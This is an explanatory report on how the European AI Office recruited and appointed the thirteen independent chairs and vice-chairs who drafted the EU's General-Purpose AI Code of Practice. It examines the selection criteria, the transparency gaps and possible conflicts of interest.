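# How the chairs of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice were chosen, and who they were

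## The job the chairs were appointed to do

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they comply with part of the European Union's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, without pay, between September 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose AI models, appointed five of them as chairs or co-chairs and eight as vice-chairs of the working groups that discussed the drafts.

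### What the AI Act requires of providers

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other firms can build into their products. Large language models are the best-known example. The chapter's duties apply to the provider, the company or body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market.

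Article 53 covers all providers. The European AI Office summarised the article's requirements in its *Call for Expression of Interest* of 30 July 2024, through which it recruited both participants and chairs. A provider must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the authorities on request. It must also give certain information to downstream providers, the firms that integrate the model into their own systems. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model presents a systemic risk.

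Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk tied to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk once its training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), though a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate other models case by case. Under Article 55, providers of these models must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate the risks, protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack, and report serious incidents. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and loss of human control among these risks.

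These provisions are short, and they leave open how much testing is enough and what a copyright policy has to contain. Whoever wrote the Code would have to decide questions like these throughout. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) use copyright to show how much discretion this left. Rightsholders wanted strict technical measures on the use of their works in training, while providers wanted more freedom, and because the law was uncertain, the Code could have favoured either side. The final text has five copyright measures, one of which requires signatories' web crawlers to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website states what automated visitors may not take.

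Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused. Providers that sign can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, and enforcement then focuses on whether they do, according to the European Commission's questions and answers. The Commission also promised leniency for the first year, until 2 August 2026, to signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment. Providers that don't sign must prove compliance by other adequate means. The Commission's announcement of the finished text, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), offered signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than providers that use those other means.

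The advantage is limited, because following the Code does not give a company a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the regulator starts by assuming the company complies. Companies earn that presumption by following a harmonised standard, a technical norm from the European standards bodies. Following the Code still matters a good deal in practice, because the AI Office can now enforce the underlying duties. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect.

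### Article 56 and the missing chairs

Under Article 56 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, the AI Office's task is to "encourage and facilitate" the drawing up of codes of practice (the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice* reproduces the full text). The article's third paragraph says the AI Office may invite providers and national authorities "to participate", while civil society organisations, industry, academia and other stakeholders, "such as downstream providers and independent experts", may "support the process".

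That is the article's only reference to independent experts. Their role is similarly modest in Recital 116, part of the explanatory preamble, under which the AI Office "could, where appropriate, consult with" stakeholders and experts. Neither text mentions chairs, vice-chairs, working groups or a plenary. The AI Office designed the chairs' role under its general mandate to facilitate, and gave the experts a much larger part than the legislators had outlined. The Act therefore contains no qualifications for a chair, test of independence or appointment procedure, and candidates had only the AI Office's call to go by on these points.

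*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, left this gap in place because it replaced paragraph 6 of Article 56 but did not change paragraph 3. Under the old paragraph 6, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body with one representative from each member state, assessed whether a code was adequate. The Commission could then give the code "general validity" across the Union by approving it through an implementing act, a binding decision subject to a committee of member-state experts. Under the new paragraph, the Commission makes the assessment, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and no longer has the power of approval. According to the amending regulation, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity.

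*Article 56 Codes of Practice*, on the site euaiact.com, sets out the amended wording, which still does not mention chairs. The AI Office has undertaken to review the Code at least every two years. If it again wants outside experts to write the text, it will have as little statutory guidance on choosing them as it had in 2024.

### Why outside experts held the pen

Because the AI Office's role was only to facilitate, someone else had to write the code. On one reading of Article 56, the providers were the obvious choice, since the AI Office may invite them "to participate". There was also a precedent in the EU's 2022 code on disinformation, which its signatories drafted. Another possibility emerged on 2 July 2024, when Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that external consultants would manage the drafting.

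Members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who had drafted the Act, objected in a letter that the Commission meant to involve only providers at first. They wrote that this risked letting providers "define concrete practices on their own terms", and asked for an "inclusive process" with voices from companies, civil society and academia. ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) covered the letter on 11 July.

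Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that participation would be by open call. The AI Office published that call on 30 July, inviting providers, downstream firms, civil society, rightsholders and academics to join a single process chaired by independent experts.

It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. ANSA (2024) described the open process as a turning point. But on the day ANSA covered the letter, Bertuzzi (2024) covered Breton's reply in *EU’s AI Office to make open call for help*. He understood that the call might come as early as the following week, so the AI Office had probably already begun preparing it. The passages of the letter that ANSA quotes are also about who should be heard, and they don't ask for independent authors.

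The call does not explicitly explain why outsiders should write the Code. The most likely reason is that the AI Office had opened the process to groups with opposed interests, and a text written by any one group would have been suspect to the others. The Office's own mandate was to facilitate, and it had nine months. Experts with no stake in the result were a reasonable choice, if it could find them. The European Commission's press release of the same day, *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024), still called the text "the Commission's upcoming draft", although outsiders were to write it.

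The consultants stayed involved. Euronews (2025) names them as Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. The call had described their role as logistical and administrative, including tasks such as consolidating comments and coordinating stakeholders.

### The working groups and the drafting cycle

Everyone whom the AI Office accepted as a participant joined the Plenary, an online assembly. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, nearly 1,000 participants took part in its first meeting; the Commission's later count for the whole process is over 1,400. The AI Office divided the Plenary into four working groups, and participants could join as many as they liked:

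- Working Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright, the Article 53 duties that apply to all providers.
- Working Group 2 dealt with identifying and assessing systemic risks, including a taxonomy of those risks that started from a proposal by the AI Office.
- Working Group 3 dealt with technical measures to mitigate systemic risks, cybersecurity among them.
- Working Group 4 dealt with risk management and governance inside the provider's own organisation, such as procedures for tracking and reporting serious incidents.

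Each of the four groups had its own chairs. The AI Office also planned to have one chair coordinate across them, as the European Commission's *Have Your Say on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* announced, but the office never designated one.

The chairs were to prepare a first draft from the responses to a public consultation, which the AI Office had opened alongside the call and which drew more than 430 responses. They would send this draft to the working groups, and three rounds of revision would follow. In each round the chairs moderated an online meeting of their group, where participants could comment aloud before having two weeks to comment in writing. The chairs then had to synthesise the comments and write the next version. By the end, according to the Commission's figures, they had taken in over 1,600 written submissions and the feedback from 40 workshops.

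The chairs had to exercise judgement as well as synthesise submissions. Under the European AI Office's terms, the final Code was to reflect the submissions "as far as possible while ensuring a convincing implementation of the legal framework". Participants were to look for common ground, but the call contained no voting rule and gave no group a veto. When rightsholders and providers wanted incompatible things, the chairs had to propose an answer, and they could write a rule that many participants disliked.

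Providers also met the chairs separately, in workshops held as part of each drafting round. The first took place on 23 October 2024. The AI Office said it held these meetings because providers were the main addressees of the Code, and it promised to keep the discussions transparent, for instance by sharing minutes with the whole Plenary. The arrangement has a basis in Article 56, which distinguishes between participating and supporting. It also meant that, in the process that followed the MEPs' complaint, providers still had a channel to the drafters that the other participants lacked. Other groups could still approach the chairs on their own initiative. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*, a public log kept for the co-chair who drafted the copyright rules, begins with a conference presentation in Munich in November 2024.

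### Who decided what

The chairs wrote the drafts and the final text, but they had no power to give that text legal effect. Others still made some important decisions on the chairs' subject.

The AI Office ran the process. It decided who was eligible for the Plenary, appointed the chairs, set the timetable and worked with the chairs and contractors on consistency between the groups. Article 56 lists the level of detail in providers' summaries of training content among the issues a code should cover, but the AI Office itself developed the template that providers must use for those summaries. It did so in parallel with the code and consulted the participants on the template.

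The AI Office and the AI Board were responsible for judging whether the finished Code was adequate, and they published their assessment on 1 August 2025. If no adequate code had been ready in time, the Commission could have imposed common rules instead. This gave providers a reason to cooperate with the chairs even when they disliked a draft.

Under the Act's definition of the AI Office, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* quotes beside the text, references to the office count as references to the Commission. The Commission therefore both chose the code's drafters and had a leading part in deciding whether their work was good enough, with the member states on the Board as the outside check.

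### From the Act's entry into force to the final Code

The European Commission first announced a target of April 2025 for the Code, and the Act set a deadline of 2 May. The chairs finished almost ten weeks after the deadline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, two days after the AI Office opens its call. |
| 25 August 2024 | The call closes to participants and to candidates for chair. |
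| September 2024 | The AI Office appoints the thirteen chairs. |
| 30 September 2024 | The Plenary holds its first meeting. |
| 23 October 2024 | The chairs hold their first workshop with providers. |
| 14 November 2024 | The first draft appears. |
| 19 December 2024 | The second draft appears. |
| January 2025 | Working groups and providers discuss the second draft with the chairs. |
| 11 March 2025 | The third draft appears. |
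| 2 May 2025 | The Act's deadline for the Code passes. |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission receives and publishes the final Code. |

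## The open call, the selection criteria and the appointment

Candidates for chair applied on the same online form as participants in the Plenary. They had 26 days, from 30 July to 18:00 on 25 August 2024, a time when much of Brussels is on holiday. The Commission published the thirteen names on 30 September, the day of the first Plenary.

### Who could apply

Academics and other independent experts could ask to be considered as chair of any of the four working groups. The European AI Office required them to submit the form, a CV and a declaration of any interests related to the Code. The call mentions no references, writing sample or interview.

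Candidates to lead the drafting did not have to live or work in the EU, but most others who used the form needed ties to it. To join the Plenary, providers and downstream firms had to show existing or planned operations in the Union, and civil society and rightsholders' organisations had to be present there and represent a wider group. Every organisation also needed an entry in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of bodies that try to influence its policies. The AI Office said it set the territorial limits because the Act regulates the EU's internal market. It exempted individual experts and organisations with relevant expertise from those limits.

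The AI Office alone chose the chairs and vice-chairs. The call gave the member states, the European Parliament and the Plenary no part in the choice. The AI Office did not commit to a number of posts, promising only chairs and, "as appropriate", vice-chairs. It was therefore free to appoint two co-chairs for the first working group, one for transparency and one for copyright, and two vice-chairs for every group.

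### What counted as expertise and ability

Section 4.2 of the call contains three criteria. Independence, the third, came with a declaration procedure of its own.

| Criterion | What the AI Office asked for | What it accepted as proof |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Expertise in the topics of any of the four working groups | Professional experience, publications, academic qualifications or posts, research projects or programmes, awards, "or similar" |
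| Ability to fulfil the role | Ability to carry out a chair's tasks in a complex process with many stakeholders, and availability from September 2024 to April 2025 | Experience of similar processes or tasks, such as synthesising comments, moderating large discussions, monitoring progress or reporting regularly |
| Independence | No financial or other interest that could affect it | A declaration of interests |

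The expertise requirement for chairs was easy to meet. Academics who only wanted to join the Plenary also had to show expertise in at least one working group's topics, and the AI Office accepted almost the same evidence from them. For chairs, it added only "related professional experience" to the list. On paper, any academic who qualified as a participant therefore had enough expertise to be a chair. Picking out the best candidates by expertise would have required ranking their evidence, and the call has no scale for that. It also sets no minimum degree, seniority or length of experience. Two of the vice-chairs the AI Office appointed were still doctoral candidates.

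The AI Office did not ask for legal training or experience of writing rules. It said the chairs needed expertise to synthesise "highly technical submissions and comments", which suggests that it mainly had scientific and engineering knowledge in mind. An April article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2025) later complained that academics, "many with no legal expertise or experience in technical standardization", were leading the drafting of a text that would influence enforcement. The article expressly did not dispute the chairs' technical competence.

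The article went too far when it also alleged that the drafting was happening without input from the European Parliament. The European Commission lists an event on 11 December 2024 to which the Parliament invited the AI Office and the chairs. The complaint about qualifications has more merit. Both copyright appointees were law professors, so the AI Office found legal expertise for the plainly legal subject. It did not require such expertise for the three groups on systemic risk, although their chairs also had to turn a few short provisions of a statute into detailed commitments. A lawyer on the AI Office's staff could advise them, but advice is a weaker safeguard than a drafter who knows how courts and regulators read a text.

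The second criterion, ability, related more directly to the chairs' work. Someone who had chaired a large committee or edited a report with many contributors could cite that experience, whatever their academic rank. But ability is harder to judge from a CV, which shows what roles a person held but rarely how well they performed. A selector who took this criterion seriously would want to talk to candidates or to people who had worked with them.

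The call said that candidates "should" demonstrate expertise and ability, but "must" be available for weekly commitments and intensive periods of work. The AI Office did not estimate the hours, so candidates with full-time jobs had to guess whether they could meet this requirement. The work eventually ran three months past the April date given in the call.

The AI Office used the same criteria for chairs, vice-chairs and the coordinating chair, although a coordinator would have needed some authority over the others.

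### Merit, and experts from outside the EU

In August 2024, before the AI Office had chosen anyone, Kai Zenner and Cornelia Kutterer argued in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* that it should select by merit and include a significant number of experts from abroad. Zenner ran the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and had worked on the negotiations over the Act. Kutterer was managing director of the consultancy Considerati and advised SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk. The two expected eight chairs and vice-chairs, perhaps with a ninth person to coordinate.

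They defined merit as having both strong technical, socio-technical or governance expertise on general-purpose models and experience of running committee work "on a European or international stage". The second condition is stricter than the call's, which accepted experience of any similar process. Their reason was that the chairs would be the "de facto pen holders" and have a lot of influence over the result.

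Zenner and Kutterer also drew on the history of the EU's code on disinformation. Many auditors of its first version, from 2018, thought that companies had committed to too little. The Commission then pushed the companies to do better, brought in civil society and, in Zenner and Kutterer's account, "strong-armed" the participants into appointing an independent academic as chair. The two believed that the AI Office had modelled its approach on this experience. If so, the office went further, because it appointed the chairs itself instead of leaving the choice to the participants.

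Zenner and Kutterer gave several reasons for looking abroad. Many leading AI safety experts worked outside the EU, and the Act requires the drafters to take international approaches into account. Zenner and Kutterer also thought internationally renowned chairs would make the Code more legitimate and make it easier for non-EU companies to align with the process.

That last reason differs from the first because it depends on reputation. A search for the best expertise should reach beyond Europe even if it finds someone unknown, but a chair chosen to win over American companies has to be someone they already respect. Reputation is a poor guide to whether a person can moderate an online meeting of several hundred people and produce a clear draft two weeks later, so an office that selects for both reputation and ability will sometimes have to choose between them.

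But Zenner and Kutterer also wrote in the article that the Code should focus on EU values and that strong EU representation among the chairs was important. They expected the AI Office to consider country and gender too, as the EU usually does. There are other arguments for European chairs. The Code explains duties under an EU statute, for models on the EU market, and its effects will mostly not fall on people who live elsewhere. A drafter who has worked with EU law is also less likely to write a commitment that the Act cannot support.

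How much these considerations conflict depends on the post. For the copyright rules, the most useful knowledge was of European law, and most people who have it work in Europe. But much of the relevant experience in evaluating the most capable models was in the places where companies build them. The call allowed foreigners to apply but left the AI Office to decide how many to appoint, and it contained no rule for weighing a better-qualified candidate from abroad against a European one.

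### The wait for names

The AI Office dealt with applications to the Plenary before it appointed the chairs. In a notice after the deadline, the European Commission said the Office was verifying applicants' eligibility using "submitted and publicly available information" and would tell all of them the outcome.

Zenner and Kutterer expected the appointments in mid-September. The AI Office had been less specific, but stated in its call that the chairs and vice-chairs would meet regularly from September onwards. On 24 September, six days before the Plenary, the Commission had still not announced anyone. That day, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission’s selection of chairs responsible for AI models’ code* that three members of the European Parliament were questioning the appointment process. He added that, as MLex understood it, a change in the Commission's leadership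 "might have disrupted" the appointments.

The timing makes this plausible, since Breton resigned as commissioner on 16 September, just when outsiders were expecting the names. But the wording is cautious, and in the same five weeks the AI Office had to check the eligibility of everyone who had applied to join the Plenary. Either cause, or both, could explain a delay of about two weeks.

Because of the delay, participants learned who would lead the drafting only on the day of their first meeting, so they had no time to raise concerns about any of the thirteen chairs before the work began. The chairs then had just over six weeks before the first draft appeared.

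### The questions from Parliament

Kroet's *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* named the three members as Axel Voss (centre-right), Svenja Hahn (liberal) and Kim van Sparrentak (green), so the concern came from more than one side of the Parliament. It did have a link to the August article, though, since Zenner worked for Voss. In a question for written answer, the three asked how the Commission was selecting the chairs and how those chairs could deliver an adequate Code in so short a time.

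The same members had already raised a similar matter. On 11 April, in *Selection procedure for and profile of the director of the European AI Office*, Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss (2024) asked the Commission how it would choose the head of the new office, how it would attract candidates with international expertise, and whether the candidates would appear at public hearings before the Parliament. The call for chairs did not provide for such hearings, and the Commission left no time for an informal one because it published the names on the morning of the first Plenary.

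When Kroet wrote on 30 September, the appointees' names were public, but the Commission had not answered the September question about how they were chosen.

The parliamentary tracking site Parltrack also lists a written question dated 5 December 2024, titled with the name of the Code followed by "Appointment of Chairs and Vice-Chairs". The same title and date appear in both *6 Written questions of Axel VOSS* and *3 Written questions of Svenja HAHN*. This could be the September question under a later date or a second question.

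There is some evidence for each reading. Neither list has a separate entry on the chairs from September, which suggests that the two members did not put two questions. But Voss's list also gives the date of 5 December to a question about Romania's presidential election and TikTok. The first round of that election was on 24 November, so that entry at least cannot be an old question with a late date. The two lists do not settle the matter, and they record questions without replies, so it is also unclear whether the Commission ever answered. A written reply to Parliament would be useful because it is an obvious place for the Commission to explain its method.

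### The criteria that appeared with the names

The Commission announced the appointments under the title *Meet the Chairs*, and IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced the text. According to the announcement, the selection criteria "prioritised expertise, independence, and ensuring geographical diversity and gender balance". Geographical diversity and gender balance are not in the call. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, later gave a slightly different list in its summary of the process.

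| Criterion | Call, July 2024 | Announcement, September 2024 | European Audiovisual Observatory's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to fulfil the role | Yes | No | As "experience" |
| Independence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geographical diversity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gender balance | No | Yes | As "gender diversity" |

The AI Office wrote in the call that the criteria "include" the three it listed, which left room for others, so it did not strictly break its own rules. Zenner and Kutterer had also predicted in August that country and gender would count, as they usually do in EU appointments. Most likely, the AI Office intended to balance the group from the start and did not think to write that down.

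The omission still put some applicants at a disadvantage. The AI Office had opened the call to researchers in places like California and Montreal by dropping the requirement of an EU presence, but they were much less likely than people who work in Brussels to guess the unwritten criteria. They might have decided differently about whether to apply, or which working group to name, if the call had mentioned geography. Unsuccessful candidates could not tell from the published criteria whether the AI Office had judged their expertise insufficient or had filled its places for people like them.

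A selector can assess each person's expertise separately, but can judge diversity only by comparing possible groups of people. Suppose the AI Office had two candidates for the last post, one with the better record and the other from a country not yet represented. The first should have won if diversity was only a tie-breaker between equally good candidates, but the second could have won if the AI Office wanted a minimum spread of countries. The result is hard to check because the announcement does not establish which rule applied, and the thirteen names are compatible with either.

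The meaning of "geographical" is also unclear. The Commission put a country after each name, but it did not always match where the person worked. For example, it listed Marietje Schaake under the Netherlands, although her posts were at Stanford, and Céline Castets-Renard under France, although she taught in Ottawa. A group can therefore look much more European by listed country than by place of work. The Commission set no target for either measure or for the proportion of women.

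The AI Office seems to have balanced fields of knowledge as well. In the announcement, the Commission praised the "unique combination of expertise" of the two co-chairs for transparency and copyright, one a computer scientist and the other a copyright lawyer. Choosing people who complement each other is sensible, but it means a strong candidate could lose a place because someone else already covered the same field.

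The announcement omitted the call's second criterion, ability to fulfil the role. Readers can only partly check it from the short biographies published with the announcement. According to his biography, Daniel Privitera was lead writer of an international report on AI safety with 75 expert co-authors, which is a closely related task. Matthias Samwald's biography covers his university post and research but no experience of moderating or synthesising, though he may well have had such experience and listed it on his CV.

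### What the AI Office did not publish

Neither the call nor the announcement contains any of the following:

- weights for the criteria, or an order of priority among them
- scores or rankings of candidates
- the names or positions of the people who assessed the applications, or any indication that they sat as a panel
- a shortlist or reserve list
- the number of people who applied to be chair or vice-chair

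The Commission's other accounts of the appointment give no more detail. On its page about the Code, it states that the AI Office "selected and appointed" the chairs from interested independent experts. Its press release on the first Plenary, *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), adds only that the selection followed the call.

Withholding the names of rejected candidates is defensible, because publishing them would embarrass people who had volunteered for unpaid work and might discourage others from applying next time. That concern hardly applies to the total number of applicants or to the weights, and the AI Office could have published the weights before it opened any applications. It could also have disclosed which officials made the assessment without revealing anything about the candidates.

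Without the total number of applicants, it is unclear how much choice the AI Office had. If forty people applied, it took about one in three and may have had few options in some fields, whereas if four hundred applied, the unpublished weighting largely determined who was chosen. Attendance at the Plenary does not indicate the number of applicants, because it included companies and associations as well as experts who did not want to be chair. The only public hint is Zenner and Kutterer's remark in August that "numerous esteemed international experts" had expressed interest.

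A fuller account may exist in slides that the AI Office shared with the Plenary. Someone requested them through AsktheEU, a website for requesting documents from EU institutions, and described them as "summarising the applications and selection process". That phrase could refer to applications to join the Plenary, in which case the slides may not cover the chairs. If they do cover the candidates for chair, the AI Office has already shown the figures to a large audience and would have little reason to withhold them from everyone else.

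## Checking independence and declaring interests

The European AI Office wrote in its call that a chair "must have no financial interest or other interest" that could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity. Candidates also "should undertake" to act independently and in the public interest. They had to declare both direct and indirect interests.

### What candidates had to declare and what ruled them out

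The duty to declare covers more interests than the ban does. A professor whose university receives money from a provider, for example, has an indirect interest and ought to declare it, but the money may go to another department and not affect how the professor would write a rule on incident reporting. The call contains almost no criteria for deciding which declared interests disqualify a candidate. It sets no sum below which an interest is too small to matter, and no number of years after which an old job stops counting. It also doesn't define "indirect", so a candidate could not tell whether to list a spouse's employer.

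Read literally, the ban covers any interest that *could* affect impartiality. Most people who knew enough about general-purpose models to draft the Code had at some point worked with the companies that build them, taken research money, or argued in public for a particular kind of regulation. The AI Office probably applied a narrower test, such as whether an interest was likely to affect the person's work, but it has not published one.

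It is also unclear whether independence was a pass-or-fail condition. The word "must" suggests that it was. But the AI Office listed independence alongside expertise and ability as criteria to "be considered", which would let it choose an outstanding expert with a minor conflict of interest over a mediocre one with none. Anyone running a similar selection should decide this before opening the applications, because otherwise they are likely to give a famous candidate more benefit of the doubt than an unknown one.

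The AI Office made these judgements itself. The call provided for no ethics committee or outside reviewer. It also does not mention checking chairs' declarations against public information, although the Office did check Plenary participants' eligibility that way. The Office had some reason to be lenient, because it had about five weeks to find people for demanding, unpaid work, and every exclusion left fewer candidates.

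Instead of rejecting a candidate with a conflict of interest, an appointing body can ask them to sell shares, give up a consultancy or stay out of the discussion of one provision. Staying out would have been feasible here, since every working group had at least three chairs and vice-chairs. The call mentions none of these options, and the AI Office has not disclosed whether it used any.

A further weakness was that the call did not require candidates to update the interests they declared when they applied. The drafting ended more than ten months after the application deadline, long enough for someone to take a new job or grant. When the European Commission (2025) recruited a scientific panel under the AI Act the following year, it did require updates.

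### Whether the declarations became public

The AI Office warned candidates that the declarations and CVs of those it appointed "might be made publicly available", but it appears never to have published either. The announcement on IEU Monitoring contains a short biography of each person but no declarations. There is no sign that anyone has obtained them through a request for documents.

The best-documented request for papers on the Code did not include the chairs' declarations of interest. In December 2025, the researcher Mateus Carvalho asked through AsktheEU for the selection slides, participant lists, workshop minutes and many other papers on the drafting. In February 2026 the Commission proposed that he limit himself to 15 documents, and he replied that this limit had no specific basis in EU law. A request for thirteen declarations would fit within the limit, but adding thirteen CVs would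 exceed it. Sebah made a closer request, *AI HLEG Declarations of Interest and internal administrative files*, for the declarations of the expert group on AI that the Commission set up in 2018. AsktheEU does not record whether the Commission released those declarations.

The biographies contain little of the information needed to check for conflicts of interest. Nuria Oliver's mentions research experience in "academia, industry, and NGOs" but names no company. Marietje Schaake's mentions "a number of not-for-profit Boards" without identifying them. Markus Anderljung's lists an adjunct fellowship and some former posts but no main employer at the time. None of the thirteen mentions shareholdings, consultancy fees or the source of a research grant. Such omissions are normal in biographies, which are meant to introduce people.

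Without seeing the declarations, an outsider who notices a tie cannot tell whether the chair disclosed it, or whether the AI Office considered it and had a good reason to accept it. Outsiders also cannot check whether the Office treated all candidates alike. This is a problem for the chairs too, because a chair criticised over an old job that they declared in full can answer only by publishing the form themselves. The public log of Alexander Peukert's meetings is useful, but it records contacts rather than interests.

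There are reasons to keep some of this private, since a declaration may include a person's savings or a relative's job, which volunteers may not want online. But the AI Office could have removed such details, or published one line on each relevant interest and what the office decided about it. Applicants knew from the call that publication was possible, so it would not have broken a promise. Under the scientific panel's rules on EUR-Lex, the public should have access to experts' declarations.

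Campaigners were alert to conflicts of interest in the drafting. In June 2025 Euronews reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, were about to complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Their complaint was about the consultancies that supported the process, so it doesn't show whether the chairs had conflicts of interest.

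### How the chairs described their own independence

All thirteen signed a statement at the front of each draft. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they described themselves as "a group of independent Chairs and Vice-Chairs" and listed independence among the reasons for their selection. Five weeks later, in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they expanded this to "independence (including absence of financial interests)". They repeated this wording in March in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

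The added phrase is stricter than the call in one respect, because the call bars only financial interests that could affect a person's independence. Taken literally, the phrase is hard to believe, since anyone with an ordinary pension fund probably owns a small part of several large technology companies. The chairs presumably meant that they had no financial interests of any importance to the Code. But the phrase also leaves out something the call covers, which is any "other interest". That can include an unpaid post or an employer's dependence on a particular donor.

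The chairs did not explain why they added the words. Participants may have asked about money during the first round, but that is a guess. The statement has some value as evidence because thirteen people with reputations to lose signed it and hundreds of participants received it. But it is the chairs' own account of why the AI Office chose them, and nobody outside the process had checked it. The Commission repeated the claim in its own words in its announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), adding "written by independent experts" to the title.

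The call sets no test of independence from the Commission itself. In the second draft, the chairs listed "legal advice from the AI Office" among the key features of the process, but they left it out of the list in the third. Taking legal advice was sensible for a text that had to fit a statute, and it is compatible with independent authorship as long as the authors can reject it. But the drafts do not show which passages came from that advice, so readers cannot judge how much the Office influenced the wording.

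### Ties that a vetter has to classify

The AI Office named no specific ties in the call. The table applies its general wording to the common ones.

| Tie | Under the call's wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Current job at a provider, seat on its board, or a large shareholding in it | Clearly excluded | The person's income or wealth depends on a company that the Code addresses |
| Former job at a provider, with no remaining stake | Left open | The call has no time limit, and it counts professional experience as expertise |
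| Publicly funded research | Clearly allowed | The call invites academics and accepts research projects as proof of expertise |
| Research money from a provider | Left open | The call does not separate a personal grant from a gift to a whole university |
| Seat on the board of a non-profit | Left open | The answer depends on what the non-profit wants from the Code |
| Former government post | Clearly allowed | The experience is relevant, and the former employer does not have to follow the Code |
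| Current post at a body that supervises AI | Left open | "Other interest" may or may not include a public duty |
| Employer that depends on donors with a view on AI policy | Left open | The call does not mention employers' funding |

Among the thirteen, Alexander Zacherl is the clearest example of past employment that could bear on independence. According to his official biography, he had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on simulations for research on AI agents that learn together. The biography gives no dates. A vetter would want to know when he left, whether he still held shares or share options in the parent company, and whether he had agreed to any continuing duties towards it. There is no indication that he had any such interest. He had since helped to build the technical research team at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. In 2024 he was working independently,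 so a list of his recent clients would also have been relevant.

The call's requirements for expertise and independence conflict in a case like this. Some of the most useful knowledge of how companies train and test large models comes from working at one, and it counts towards the expertise criterion. Excluding all former employees would have deprived the AI Office of that knowledge. A fixed interval, such as two years since leaving, would have been a reasonable compromise, and candidates could have checked for themselves whether they met it. The rule for the scientific panel is firmer, but it bars only people who currently have a job or contract with a provider.

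Most of the thirteen worked at universities or research institutes, so research funding was probably the tie that the AI Office met most often. Yoshua Bengio was scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded, and Oliver directed the ELLIS Alicante Foundation. A director usually has some responsibility for an institution's income, so a large donation from a company would be closer to a personal interest for the director than for a junior researcher there. Even so, a doctoral candidate may depend entirely on one grant. The biographies do not list the funders of any of this work.

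Providers can also support research without paying for it, for example by giving academics free computing time or early access to a model. A researcher whose next paper depends on access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even though such support is hardly a "financial interest" in the everyday sense. The phrase "other interest" is broad enough to cover it, but applicants would have had to think of declaring it unprompted. Asking them specifically about computing credits and model access would have produced more consistent answers than a general request for interests.

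**Board seats.** A seat on a provider's board would be easy to judge, but the biographies mention none. Schaake's non-profit boards are harder to assess because her biography doesn't name them. With the names, an outsider could identify most of the non-profits that would matter, such as any lobbying on the AI Act, and rule out those with no position on AI. A later Commission appointment drew scrutiny because the board post was public. Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) reports that 41 centre-left members of the European Parliament raised concerns about Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, who chaired the German company Siemens.

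Three of the vice-chairs, Zacherl, Anderljung and Nitarshan Rajkumar, had worked for the UK government, and Schaake had been a member of the European Parliament until 2019. Former officials may favour the approach they helped to design, but that is a habit of thought, and the call treats experience of similar processes as a qualification. Oliver's case is less simple because she still held her post. She was an independent board member of Spain's supervisory agency for AI, and Spain has a seat on the AI Board, which later assessed the Code. The connection is weak, since Spain was one of 27 states and she was not a government delegate. It would still belong in a declaration, and a cautious vetter would record why it was acceptable.

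**Donors to the expert's employer.** Daniel Privitera ran the KIRA Center, a non-profit in Berlin that works on AI policy. Anderljung had been deputy director of GovAI, a research centre whose stated mission is to "help institutions make better AI governance decisions" (*Annual Report 2024*, 2025). Organisations like these need funding, and people who fund work on AI policy often hope to move that policy in a particular direction. Even if a donor has nothing to gain financially from the Code, an expert whose salary depends on the next grant could find it awkward to write a rule that the donor considers too weak or too strict.

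Donors tend to support researchers who already agree with them, and a grant then adds little to the bias those researchers would have had anyway. The risk is greater when one donor provides most of an organisation's budget, because staff who change their minds have little other funding to rely on. A vetter could therefore ask what share of the budget came from the largest donor and whether that donor had taken a position on the AI Act. Excluding everyone with such an employer would have removed many of the experts who worked outside both companies and universities.

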